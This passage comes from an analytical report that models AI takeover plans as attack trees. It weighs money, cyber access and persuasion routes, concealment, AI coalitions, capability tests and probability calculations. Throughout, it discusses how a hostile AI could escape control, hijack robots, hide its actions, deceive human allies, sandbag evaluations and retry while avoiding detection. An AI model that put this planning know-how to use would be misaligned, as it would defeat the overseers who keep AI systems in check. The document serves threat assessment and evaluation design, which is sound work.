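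Robots would change the stage of holding control even if their owners bought them for ordinary purposes. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a hostile AI could take control of millions of robots through a single software update, perhaps by exploiting a flaw that many of them share. Cyber access would then give the AI both labour and physical force. People might also be less able to recover, because workers with repair skills could be scarce once robots had taken over the repairs. The danger depends greatly on what the robots can do, and Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid.

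If robots could do all the maintenance and a system could keep control of them, cyber access alone would be enough to hold power. Until then, the need for persuasion might shrink gradually. Armed robots could frighten workers into staying, and making a visible threat takes less skill than winning people over with an argument.

### Concealment and the cost of adding a route

The system also has to stay hidden until it holds control, and each route leaves its own evidence: payments appear in accounts, break-ins may appear in computer logs, and people who have heard a proposal can repeat it. The system stays hidden only if every route it uses stays hidden, so concealment is an AND node with one branch for each of those routes.

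The eight patterns for combining routes assumed that an extra route never does harm. Concealment breaks that assumption. Suppose that, at a best-shot stage, money has a 60% chance of working and a 90% chance of staying hidden. If discovery ends the plan, the overall chance is

0.60 × 0.90 = 54%.

Now the system adds cyber access, which has a 50% chance of working and a 70% chance of staying hidden. If everything is independent and it uses both routes at once, the chance that at least one works rises to 80%, but the overall chance falls:

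0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 50%.

In this example, the second route helps only if its chance of staying hidden is above 75%. At a weakest-link stage, the system can't drop the risky route, because it needs every route.

Some preparations are hard to hide. AI Impacts considers an AI that practises making chips and maintaining its hardware before it turns on people. Practice would reduce the risk of failing later, but people could detect it much more easily than deception about the AI's goals. RAND's geoengineering scenario has the same problem on a larger scale, because the AI would have to produce a few hundred million tonnes of gas, by Scientific American's estimate, without international monitors finding out.

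Human helpers can also expose a plan, so automation could make concealment easier as well as reduce the need for persuasion. Forethought observes that nobody can secretly build a serious army today, because it takes many people a long time. A machine workforce could build one faster, with no human workers who might alert the authorities. But the factories would still use materials and electricity, which other people might notice.

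An AI can also stay partly concealed after an attack that everyone sees. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. While governments blame each other for such an attack, they don't know that they need to stop the AI agents behind it.

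### Several AI systems, or one with human allies

A system that lacks a route might find a partner that has it. Suppose that system A has levels of 9 in money, 4 in cyber access and 1 in persuasion, while system B has 2, 3 and 8. If they can use each other's abilities freely, the pair has the higher of the two levels in each route, which gives 9, 4 and 8.

| Type of stage | A alone | B alone | Together |
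|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot: M or C or P | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Persuasion with either of the others: P and (M or C) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Weakest-link: M and C and P | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Pooling doesn't help A at a best-shot stage, but it helps a lot at a stage where several routes have to work together. An analyst who tests systems one at a time could therefore miss a threat that exists only when the systems are combined.

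Partners can cover for each other's weakest routes only if those routes differ. Copies of one model are probably the easiest allies to find, but they all have the same weakest route. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, pooled their discoveries but gained no new route, because they all relied on cyber access.

Different AI systems working together would have to find each other, agree on who does what, act at the right time and divide the gains, without a court to enforce their agreement. They could also free ride on each other, a problem that a single planner avoids. Free riding should be a smaller problem at a weakest-link stage, because a partner that holds back its route ruins the plan for itself too. But the power to ruin the plan also gives the partner with the scarcest route a strong bargaining position. Each partner needs to hide its own activities, and it also learns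 enough about the others to expose them, perhaps in exchange for better treatment.

Human allies are useful to an AI because, unlike it, they have hands, legal identities and sometimes public office. They may not realise they are helping it take over. Forethought describes a scenario in which people stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, then hold power until the systems take it from them. The coup combines the people's authority with the systems' abilities, without any real agreement about the final goal. The systems must deceive the people successfully, but this takes much less coordination than an open alliance.

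Allies might also join late. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two AI systems announce that they are the new government, and a sizeable minority of people accept them. These supporters include staff of the company that made the robots, who understand what the machines can do. Together they win a global war, but the AI systems later kill the remaining people when the economy no longer needs humans. The story is an illustration, not evidence that people would behave this way. It does show one reason potential allies might refuse, since they would be protected only while they were useful.

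Better AI may reduce the number of allies a coup needs. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that cyber abilities as strong as the model's would let a smaller coalition cause targeted disruption. A smaller coalition is easier to coordinate and to hide. But disrupting a government is easier than running one, so the argument applies more to the start of a coup than to what follows.

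### Verdicts on the later stages

| Stage or condition | Needed together today | Replaceable | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling institutions and physical systems that can coerce | Persuasion, with either money or cyber access | Money and cyber access can replace each other | Automated forces that a system could hack, gain through insiders or build |
| Holding control against correction | Money, cyber access and persuasion | Loyal people could replace money and cyber access | Robots that maintain the machines and obey whoever controls their software |
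| Concealment, until the system is holding control | Secrecy in every route in use | A route can be left out only where the stage doesn't need it | Automation that leaves fewer human witnesses, or better detection |

The earlier stages, up to obtaining labour, need either persuasion alone or cyber access and money. Leaving concealment aside and assuming that success carries over between stages, the whole plan today is

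(P or (C and M)) and (P and (M or C)) and (M and C and P) = M and C and P.

The whole plan needs all three routes because its last stage does. If machines could fight, do all the physical work and maintain themselves, cyber access would be enough at every stage, though the system would need far more access than the agents in the Hugging Face incident had. With or without such machines, a partner could supply a route the system lacks.

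Armies might become automated long before power stations and chip factories do. Controlling institutions would then be a best-shot stage, while holding control would still need all three routes. In that case, a system with only cyber access might seize power, but it would probably lose it unless its robot soldiers could keep millions of people at work.

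## Measuring which route is strongest and which is weakest

A best-shot stage depends on an AI system's strongest route and a weakest-link stage on its weakest, so no single score shows how close the system is to completing a takeover plan. For example, a system with levels of 9, 4 and 1 on three routes has the same average, 4.67, as a system with levels of 5, 5 and 4. The first system does better at a best-shot stage (9 against 5) and worse at a weakest-link stage (1 against 4).

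Measurements are also uncertain, and the type of stage determines which uncertainty is worth reducing. Suppose tests score a system 7 to 9 on money, 5 to 8 on cyber access, and 1 to 6 on persuasion. At a best-shot stage, its result is between 7 and 9. A better test of persuasion would not narrow that range, because even a 6 is below the lowest score for money. At a weakest-link stage, its result is between 1 and 6, so the persuasion test is the one worth improving, and a more exact score for money would make no difference.

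### Money

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do work that people have paid for. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it does at least as well as the professional.

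The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise is due partly to better models and partly to the test conditions. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. An escaped system might work under worse conditions, although it could also set up its own critic.

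An automation rate is not an income either. The average project cost $633. If an agent's success did not depend on the price, a rate of 15.8% would bring in about $100 per project attempted, and a rate of 41.3% about $261. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. An agent that spent the full $150 would lose about $50 per project at the lower rate and make about $111 at the higher one. So the improvement since July could be the difference between a system that needs someone else's money to keep running and one that can pay its own way. (An agent that could tell in advance which projects it would fail could make a profit at the lower rate too.)

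The index leaves out much of the work of earning a living. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people, and the agents don't have to find clients, agree a price or get paid. Trials in which an AI runs a business cover more of this. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into giving them discounts. A second trial, with newer models and better tools, mostly made a profit. An office shop is an easy test, since the owner supplies the premises and wants the business to succeed.

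Raising a model's effort setting does not always improve its business results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort rather than at the maximum. Testers who try only the maximum setting could therefore underestimate a model.

A good score on one kind of paid work may not carry over to another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 barely improves on Opus 5.5 in some benchmarks but calls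 its gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important. An analyst who looked only at a general index would miss both differences.

Some earnings may depend on persuasion. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce a much better-looking picture. The judges noticed the mismatch, but a client who never opened the model might have paid.

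### Cyber access

A test of cyber access should require an agent to complete a whole chain of steps, because finding one flaw rarely gives an attacker control of anything useful. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) uses several simulated networks that an agent must get into, establish itself in and spread through. The agents completed a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks in June 2026 but were not yet reliable from start to finish.

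AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps (69%) and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts (30%). The 30% matters more for a takeover plan, because a chain of steps is an AND node, where every step must succeed. But that rate may be too high for a well-defended company, since the simulated network had no active defenders and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

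Reports of real attacks have the opposite weakness, because the defences are real but people help the AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds growing evidence from AI companies' analyses that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. We can't conclude that the AI would have got 80% of the way alone, because without those decisions a campaign might have failed at the start.

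The Hugging Face incident is more informative than either kind of evidence, because the agents got past a real company's defences without anyone directing them. But it is only one case, so it doesn't show how often the same agents would have failed to break into other companies.

Comparing models on this route is also difficult. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks for the CyScenarioBench benchmark, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Comparisons within one company are more reliable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack, but a system doesn't need them if known methods still work on its targets.

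Safeguards can also lower a score. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity safeguards and Mythos is for approved organisations that need to do security or biomedical work. The Mythos results are the better guide for assessing a takeover plan, because an escaped system would leave behind any filters that its developer runs alongside it.

### Persuasion

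Most experiments on AI persuasion measure changes of opinion. In three experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and a well-chosen instruction raised it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or personalising the arguments made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

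In a smaller trial by Salvi and colleagues, also from 2025, about 900 participants debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties.

These are large effects for a short conversation, but people risk nothing by changing a survey answer, and they may not act on their new opinion. In a takeover plan, the AI has to persuade people to risk their jobs or their freedom, for example by releasing a system or disobeying a government. An opinion experiment can show that an AI system argues well, but not how many people would take that kind of risk.

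There is much less evidence about whether AI models can change what people do. In 2024, Benton and colleagues tested whether models could steer people towards bad decisions under time pressure, and the models did better than the baselines. This is closer to what a takeover plan requires, although the participants were cooperative and had little to lose. However, the software maintainer refused the AISI agent's malicious change in July 2026, though one refusal is weak evidence of how often others would agree.

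Anthropic's influence-campaign test scores how well a model can plan and run a covert operation in a simulation. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test shows whether a system can organise a campaign, but simulated people may be easier or harder to convince than real ones.

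Stages also differ in how many people the system has to persuade. To escape, it might need to persuade only one employee. If each of 100 people independently had a 2% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agreed would be about 87%, so an average effect close to zero could hide a serious danger. However, if each also had a 2% chance of reporting the request, the chance that nobody reported it would be only 13%. To keep control when people try to correct it, the system needs a great many people to cooperate. The average matters much more there, so a single persuasion score can't serve for both stages.

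### A common measure for the three routes

The headline numbers invite an analyst to rank the routes, but they count different things.

| Route | Typical score | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41.3% of projects | Work that a client would accept | Finding clients, getting paid, staying hidden |
| Cyber access | 22 of 32 steps | Progress through a simulated attack | Active defenders |
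| Persuasion | Percentage points of agreement | Changes in stated opinion | Costly or risky action |

The table doesn't show that cyber access is stronger than money, even though 22 out of 32 is more than 41.3%. AISI could lower the cyber score by adding difficult steps, and Mazeika and colleagues could have raised the money score by choosing easier projects, without making any system more or less dangerous. The minimum and maximum rules assume that a 4 in one route means the same as a 4 in another, which isn't true of these scores.

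Ranking systems on one route is much easier than ranking the routes of one system. The Center for AI Safety found this when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge put models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). But it gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8% instead of 8.33%. These errors would be tolerable when only comparing models on freelance work, but an estimate nearly three times too high could easily reverse a comparison between one model's money route and its cyber-access route.

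The highest published scores for different routes usually come from different models. An analyst who combined these scores would be describing a single system that doesn't exist, although several systems working together might come close to it.

To make results comparable across routes, testers would record how often a system completes the stage by each route without human help, against realistic defences and within the same time limit and budget. For obtaining computing power, success might mean keeping a model running for a month on computers that its developer doesn't control, whether the system rented them, hacked into them or talked someone into lending them.

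The right test depends on the type of stage. At a best-shot stage, testers would allow one route at a time and measure how often it is enough. At a weakest-link stage, the system needs all three routes, so every route would score zero on that test. Testers would instead supply two of the routes and make the system provide the third. To test persuasion, for example, they could give the system ample funds and access to the relevant computers, then measure how often it wins the cooperation it still needs. The route with the lowest success rate would be the bottleneck.

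Such tests would need many attempts. Suppose that a system completes a stage in 8 of 20 attempts with money, 5 of 20 with cyber access and 1 of 20 with persuasion. The rates are 40%, 25% and 5%, but the 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what true rates could have produced these results, overlap:

| Route | Rate | Interval with 20 attempts | Interval with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
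| Money | 40% | 19% to 64% | 33% to 47% |
| Cyber access | 25% | 9% to 49% | 19% to 32% |
| Persuasion | 5% | 0.1% to 25% | 2% to 9% |

The testers could not be confident about the order of the routes with 20 attempts, but they could with 200 attempts and the same success rates. Having few attempts is the biggest problem for a route that never succeeds. If all 20 attempts fail, a true success rate of up to about 14% would still be reasonably consistent with the results.

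A system might also deliberately perform badly on tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A system could mislead testers more easily about a weakest-link stage, because hiding its ability in just one route would make the whole stage look out of reach. At a best-shot stage, it would have to hide its ability in every route strong enough to complete the stage.

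Full tests of the later stages will never exist, because no responsible tester would let an AI system rob a real bank or talk a real soldier into mutiny. The best substitutes are copies of real organisations with professional defenders, volunteers who risk a real but limited loss, and careful investigation of incidents. On present evidence, cyber access looks like the strongest route for getting into places where a system is not supposed to be, because it is the only route with a well-documented success against real defences without human direction. The money route has improved fastest on a public test. Persuading people to take risky action is the hardest route to rank because it has the least evidence, but that lack of evidence reflects how few people have measured it and does not show that it is the weakest.

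### Grading the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk and colleagues graded 19 existing studies rather than measuring AI systems directly. The studies cover eight properties that published threat models link to loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only looked right in training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a system), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception.

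Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measures the property it is supposed to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. The majority rating was used. A study with a serious failing on any of the three was labelled "speculative", whichever way its results pointed. The others were labelled "weakly" or "highly" plausible if they supported the property, and "weakly" or "highly" implausible if they counted against it.

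Persuasion was rated weakly plausible, based on the debate study by Salvi and colleagues and the decision experiment by Benton and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues doubted that either study would generalise well. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because its two studies disagreed. Pan and colleagues found evidence that models could copy themselves, while RepliBench suggested that they could not yet do so.

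These ratings grade the evidence for each ability, not the ability itself, so they don't show that AI systems are better at persuasion than at replication. An ability on which two studies agree is rated higher than a stronger ability on which two studies disagree. The ratings also depend on how strict the rater is. A stricter rater would lower persuasion to speculative, and a more generous one would raise replication to weakly plausible, level with persuasion.

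The evidence is also old. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and the systems they cover date from mid-2025 at the latest. The Palisade experiments on self-replication came later. They might not have earned a high rating either, because their targets were easy, but they weaken the older evidence against self-replication.

The ratings can't show which of the three routes is strongest, because none of the eight properties is the ability to make money and replication covers only part of cyber access. They are more useful as a warning about test quality, since none of the studies did well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suspect that for the most dangerous abilities, researchers may never be able to do much better without taking unacceptable risks. They treat this as a limit on the possible evidence, not as a sign that the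 abilities are missing.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly by influence, which might exaggerate the danger because striking results attract more attention than null results. They point out that even with this selection, no property was rated above weakly plausible. That would be more reassuring if the low ratings came from negative results, but they come mostly from weaknesses in the experiments.

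Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight ratings into one for loss of control. The threat models describe the properties as necessary, but nobody has shown that having all of them would be enough, and there is no validated model of how they interact. Some may depend on others. For example, a system may have to recognise that it is being tested before it can reliably hide an ability. Ordinary skills such as writing code and searching the web also matter, and the studies did not systematically account for them.

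The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap as a disagreement among experts about which combination of capabilities a loss of control would require. Better tests alone can't settle this, because two experts could agree on how capable a system is in every route and still disagree about how dangerous it is, if one thinks any single route is enough and the other thinks the plan needs all three.

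## Calculating the cost and probability of a whole plan

After drawing the tree and estimating how likely each route is to work, an analyst can calculate the whole plan's probability of success. The result depends heavily on how the successes are assumed to be related. With the same estimates for money, cyber access and persuasion, a plan can look 18 times as likely to succeed under one assumption as under another. The numbers for takeover plans in this section are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

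### Rules for cost and probability

Under Schneier's rules, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In his safe example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If a pay rise increased the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because another branch, such as hiring thugs to make threats, would then be the cheapest.

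Here, the earlier costs of 1 for money, 3 for cyber access and 5 for persuasion are the costs of trying each route once at a stage. A plan with three best-shot stages that each use only money, and one weakest-link stage that uses all three routes, costs 3 × 1 + (1 + 3 + 5) = 12.

The rules for probability are simple if the successes are independent, which means that learning whether one route worked tells you nothing about the others. The probability of an AND node is the product of its branches' probabilities. An OR node fails only if every branch fails, so its probability is one minus the product of the failure probabilities. If money has a 0.3 chance of working, cyber access 0.5 and persuasion 0.2, then

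best-shot stage = 1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72

weakest-link stage = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03

whole plan = 0.72³ × 0.03 ≈ 0.011.

The plan has about a 1.1% chance of success. Without the weakest-link stage it would have a 37% chance.

The cheapest version of a plan may be a poor bet. The 12-unit version tries only money at the best-shot stages, so its chance is 0.3³ × 0.03, or less than one in a thousand. Trying every route at every stage costs 36 units and gives the full 1.1%. Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, a survey of attack-tree methods, point out that the standard calculation handles only one quantity at a time. One remedy they describe is to keep every option that no other option beats on both cost and probability. For a best-shot stage, the options are:

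| Routes tried | Cost | Chance that at least one works | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 30% | Yes |
| Cyber access | 3 | 50% | Yes |
| Money and cyber access | 4 | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 5 | 20% | No |
| Money and persuasion | 6 | 44% | No |
| Cyber access and persuasion | 8 | 60% | No |
| All three | 9 | 72% | Yes |

With these numbers, persuasion is worth trying at a best-shot stage only if the planner is already trying the other two routes. At a weakest-link stage, the planner has to try all three.

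Some attack-tree calculations give the probability of success for the single attack most likely to work, instead of the probability that any attack works. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, use the example of a thief who wants someone's PIN. Stealing the notebook that contains it has a 7% chance of working, and a two-step attack on the encryption has a 0.95 × 0.01 chance, or about 1%. The calculation gives 7%, but a thief who tried both attacks would have about a 7.9% chance. The gap is wider when there are several good alternatives. In the takeover example, the single attack most likely to work uses cyber access at every best-shot stage and has a 0.4% chance, about a third of the 1.1% for a system that can try everything.

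### When one cause drives every route

An AI's chances of success at making money, hacking and persuading are probably not independent. A very capable system would probably be better than a weak one at all three, and a careless society would be easier to exploit through any of them.

At the opposite extreme, a single common cause determines which routes work. For example, the difficulty of the whole undertaking could be a number drawn at random between 0 and 100, with cyber access working if it is below 50, money if it is below 30, and persuasion if it is below 20. Each route has the same chance as before, but persuasion now works only when the other two do. A best-shot stage succeeds whenever cyber access works, which is 50% of the time, and a weakest-link stage succeeds whenever persuasion works, which is 20% of the time. The system passes all four stages whenever the number is below 20,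 so the whole plan has a 20% chance of success.

An OR node now takes the highest probability among its branches, and an AND node takes the lowest. These are Hirshleifer's best-shot and weakest-link rules, applied to probabilities instead of contributions to a public good.

The common cause makes a best-shot stage harder, because the backup routes fail whenever the best one does. It makes a weakest-link stage much easier, because the three successes occur together. It also links the stages to one another, and the plan needs all of them, so overall it raises the chance of success about 18-fold, from 1.1% to 20%.

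The two assumptions also lead to different conclusions about progress. Suppose that the system becomes much better at hacking, and the chance that cyber access works rises from 0.5 to 0.9:

| | Cyber access at 0.5 | Cyber access at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything independent | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| One common cause | 20% | 20% |

The plan becomes four times as likely to succeed if its stages are independent, but no more likely if one common cause decides the outcome of every stage, because the plan still fails whenever persuasion fails. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the danger and be too alarmed by the news about hacking.

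Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. One way to handle them is to name the common cause, calculate the plan separately for each of its possible values, and average the results at the end. For example, suppose that the system is equally likely to be strong or weak:

| | Money | Cyber access | Persuasion | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong system | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 11.4% |
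| Weak system | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.003% |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.7% |

The plan's chance of success is now 5.7%, five times the original figure, even though each route has the same average chance as before and the routes are independent once we know which kind of system it is. Averaging each route's chance across the kinds of system and then multiplying would give 1.1% again, because it leaves out the fact that successes tend to occur in the same systems.

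There is some evidence for a common factor. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reports a test of 13 frontier models in contained scenarios, where the models pursued misaligned objectives while trying to evade monitoring. A single score for each model correlated at 0.84 with its rate of loss-of-control failures, averaged over four kinds of risk. But the averaging hides differences between the kinds of risk, and the test didn't measure how well the models can earn money, hack or persuade. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own tasks, despite their similar general scores, is evidence against a perfect common factor. Nobody has measured how closely success with money, cyber access and persuasion are correlated.

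A common cause has a different effect when there are many attempts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate a risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the whole sequence is to happen, and how much harm it does. That works well for crimes that recur every year. A takeover is irreversible, so the relevant figure is the chance that any attempt ever succeeds. With 100 independent attempts at 1.1% each, that chance is 68%. If one common cause makes all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%, as it is for a single attempt. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk from a single attempt but can overstate the risk from a long series. Attempts by copies of one model against the same defences are unlikely to be close to independent.

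### When several branches depend on the same skill

The 1.1% figure is also calculated as if getting money at one stage were independent of getting it at the next. A system that can make enough money to rent computers may well be able to pay workers too. If the same success appears in several branches, working up the tree one node at a time gives the wrong probability.

The earlier fragment of the plan, in which a system needs computing power and labour, shows why. Leaving out concealment, the tree is

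(M or C) and (M or P).

The two OR nodes have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.44, and their product is 0.286. But that product is too low if money works for both purposes or for neither. The system then succeeds if money works (probability 0.3) or if money fails and both other routes work (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.07), so the correct probability is 0.37.

The same error affects cost calculations. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which the shared step costs 2 and the others cost 3 and 4. The shared step is the cheapest branch of each OR node, so the AND node counts it twice and gives a total of 4. The attacker performs that step only once, so the real cost is 2. Both the probability and cost errors make the plan look harder than it is.

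Sometimes the analyst can fix this by redrawing the tree. "M or (C and P)" means the same as the formula above but mentions money only once, and the ordinary rules then give 0.37. In a larger tree it may be impossible to mention every success just once, and analysts can use a binary decision diagram instead. This is a flowchart that asks about one success at a time and never asks about the same one twice on any path. For the fragment, it has three questions:

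1. Does money work? If so, the plan succeeds. If not, go to question 2.
2. Does cyber access work? If not, the plan fails. If so, go to question 3.
3. Does persuasion work? If so, the plan succeeds. If not, it fails.

The probabilities of the paths that end in success add up to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. A computer can build such a diagram from any tree and merge identical parts.

The calculation is fast once the diagram exists, but in the worst case the diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches can share steps, so no known method is fast for every large tree. In practice the diagrams are often compact, and an analyst can save work by calculating separately any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest. A takeover tree with three routes at each of five stages has only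 15 leaves, so a computer could check all 32,768 combinations.

The minimum and maximum rules do not have this problem, because counting a number twice changes a sum or a product but not which number is smallest or largest. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple method is still correct for such rules, even when branches share steps. An analyst who uses levels such as 9, 4 and 1, or who assumes a single common cause, can therefore work up the tree one node at a time.

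Shared skills greatly affect the whole plan's chance of success. Suppose the three routes are independent of one another, but each route either works at every stage or fails at every stage. In the four-stage example, any system that gets through the weakest-link stage has all three routes, so it also gets through the other stages. The plan's chance of success is then 3%.

The next table makes the same comparison for the five-stage plan, using the pattern that each stage seems to follow today.

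| How successes are related | Four-stage example | Five-stage plan |
|---|---|---|
| Every success is separate | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| Each route works at every stage or at none | 3% | 3% |
| One common cause decides everything | 20% | 20% |

For the five-stage plan, the highest figure is about 270 times the lowest, even though the chances for money, cyber access and persuasion are the same in every row. Adding a fifth stage lowers the result only if every success is separate. The multiple-stage error depends on the same assumption.

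### Retries, detection and changing course

The calculations so far assume one try with each route at each stage. If the system could make a second, independent try with every route, the chance of success would rise from 72% to 92% at a best-shot stage and from 3% to 14% at a weakest-link stage. The whole plan's chance of success would rise from 1.1% to 10.8%. Repeating the whole plan once would raise it only to 2.2%. Repeating single steps helps more because the system keeps its earlier successes.

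A second try doesn't raise the probability of success if it would fail for the same reason as the first. If the plan's difficulty is fixed in advance, as in the common-cause example, its probability of success stays at 20% however often the system tries.

Detection limits retries too. Suppose that each try has a 10% chance of working and a 5% chance of exposing the plan, and that otherwise the system can try again. Its chance of eventually succeeding is

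0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) ≈ 67%.

If each try has a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of exposure, the system eventually succeeds 33% of the time. This result depends on the ratio between the two chances, so even a route that rarely works can be dangerous if nobody notices the failures. Limiting the number of tries also reduces the risk. With a 5% chance of exposure and a lockout after three tries, the system succeeds only 26% of the time.

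A planner may also choose not to try everything. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, model an attacker who compares the expected gain with costs and penalties. In their example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step has an 80% chance of working and costs 1,100 in expenses and penalties, and success is worth 10,000. Trying only A and C has an expected profit of

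0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200.

Trying all three raises the chance of success to 76.8% and the expected profit to 4,380, so the backup is worth paying for. It would not be worth its cost if success were worth less than about 8,600. Control of the world would be worth far more to a power-seeking system than the price of a few extra attempts, so expense is unlikely to deter it, though the risk of exposure might.

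Jürgenson and Willemson's attacker chooses a list of steps in advance and tries all of them. A real attacker would stop or change course after a failure, and Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) model this in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*. In their model, each obstacle takes a certain time per attempt and locks the attacker out after a set number of failures, and the chance of getting past it never rises after a failure. Success is worth less the longer the attack takes, which is mathematically the same as a constant risk of detection. Tan and colleagues prove that the attacker's best policy is to score every available obstacle and always try the one with the highest score. The score depends on both how easy the obstacle is to get past and what lies behind it.

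In one of their examples, an attacker can choose between two routes. The slow route takes 2.5 units of time and always works unless the attack is detected first. With a constant detection rate of 1 per unit of time, the attacker has an e^−2.5, or 8.2%, chance of finishing undetected. The other route starts with an obstacle that takes 1 unit and can always be overcome. Behind it are 20 more obstacles, and overcoming any one of them is enough to reach the target. The attacker can try each of these only once, and each try takes 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of working. An attacker who starts with this route and switches to the slow one if all 20 tries fail has a 17.7% chance of success.

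Someone who drew a separate copy of the opening obstacle in front of each of the 20 others would wrongly conclude that the slow route was better. An attacker who took that route would have less than half the best possible chance of success. In a takeover plan, escaping the developer's control could be such an opening obstacle, since a system that escapes once can then try many ways of getting money and computers.

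The model leaves out common causes, because it makes the chance of getting past an obstacle depend only on earlier failures at that same obstacle. In reality, if a system failed to persuade ten people, both the system and anyone watching it would learn something about its chances of persuading the eleventh.

### What published models assume

Researchers have published several calculations of this kind for AI-related attacks. None covers a whole takeover, but each required the same choices about structure that a takeover calculation would.

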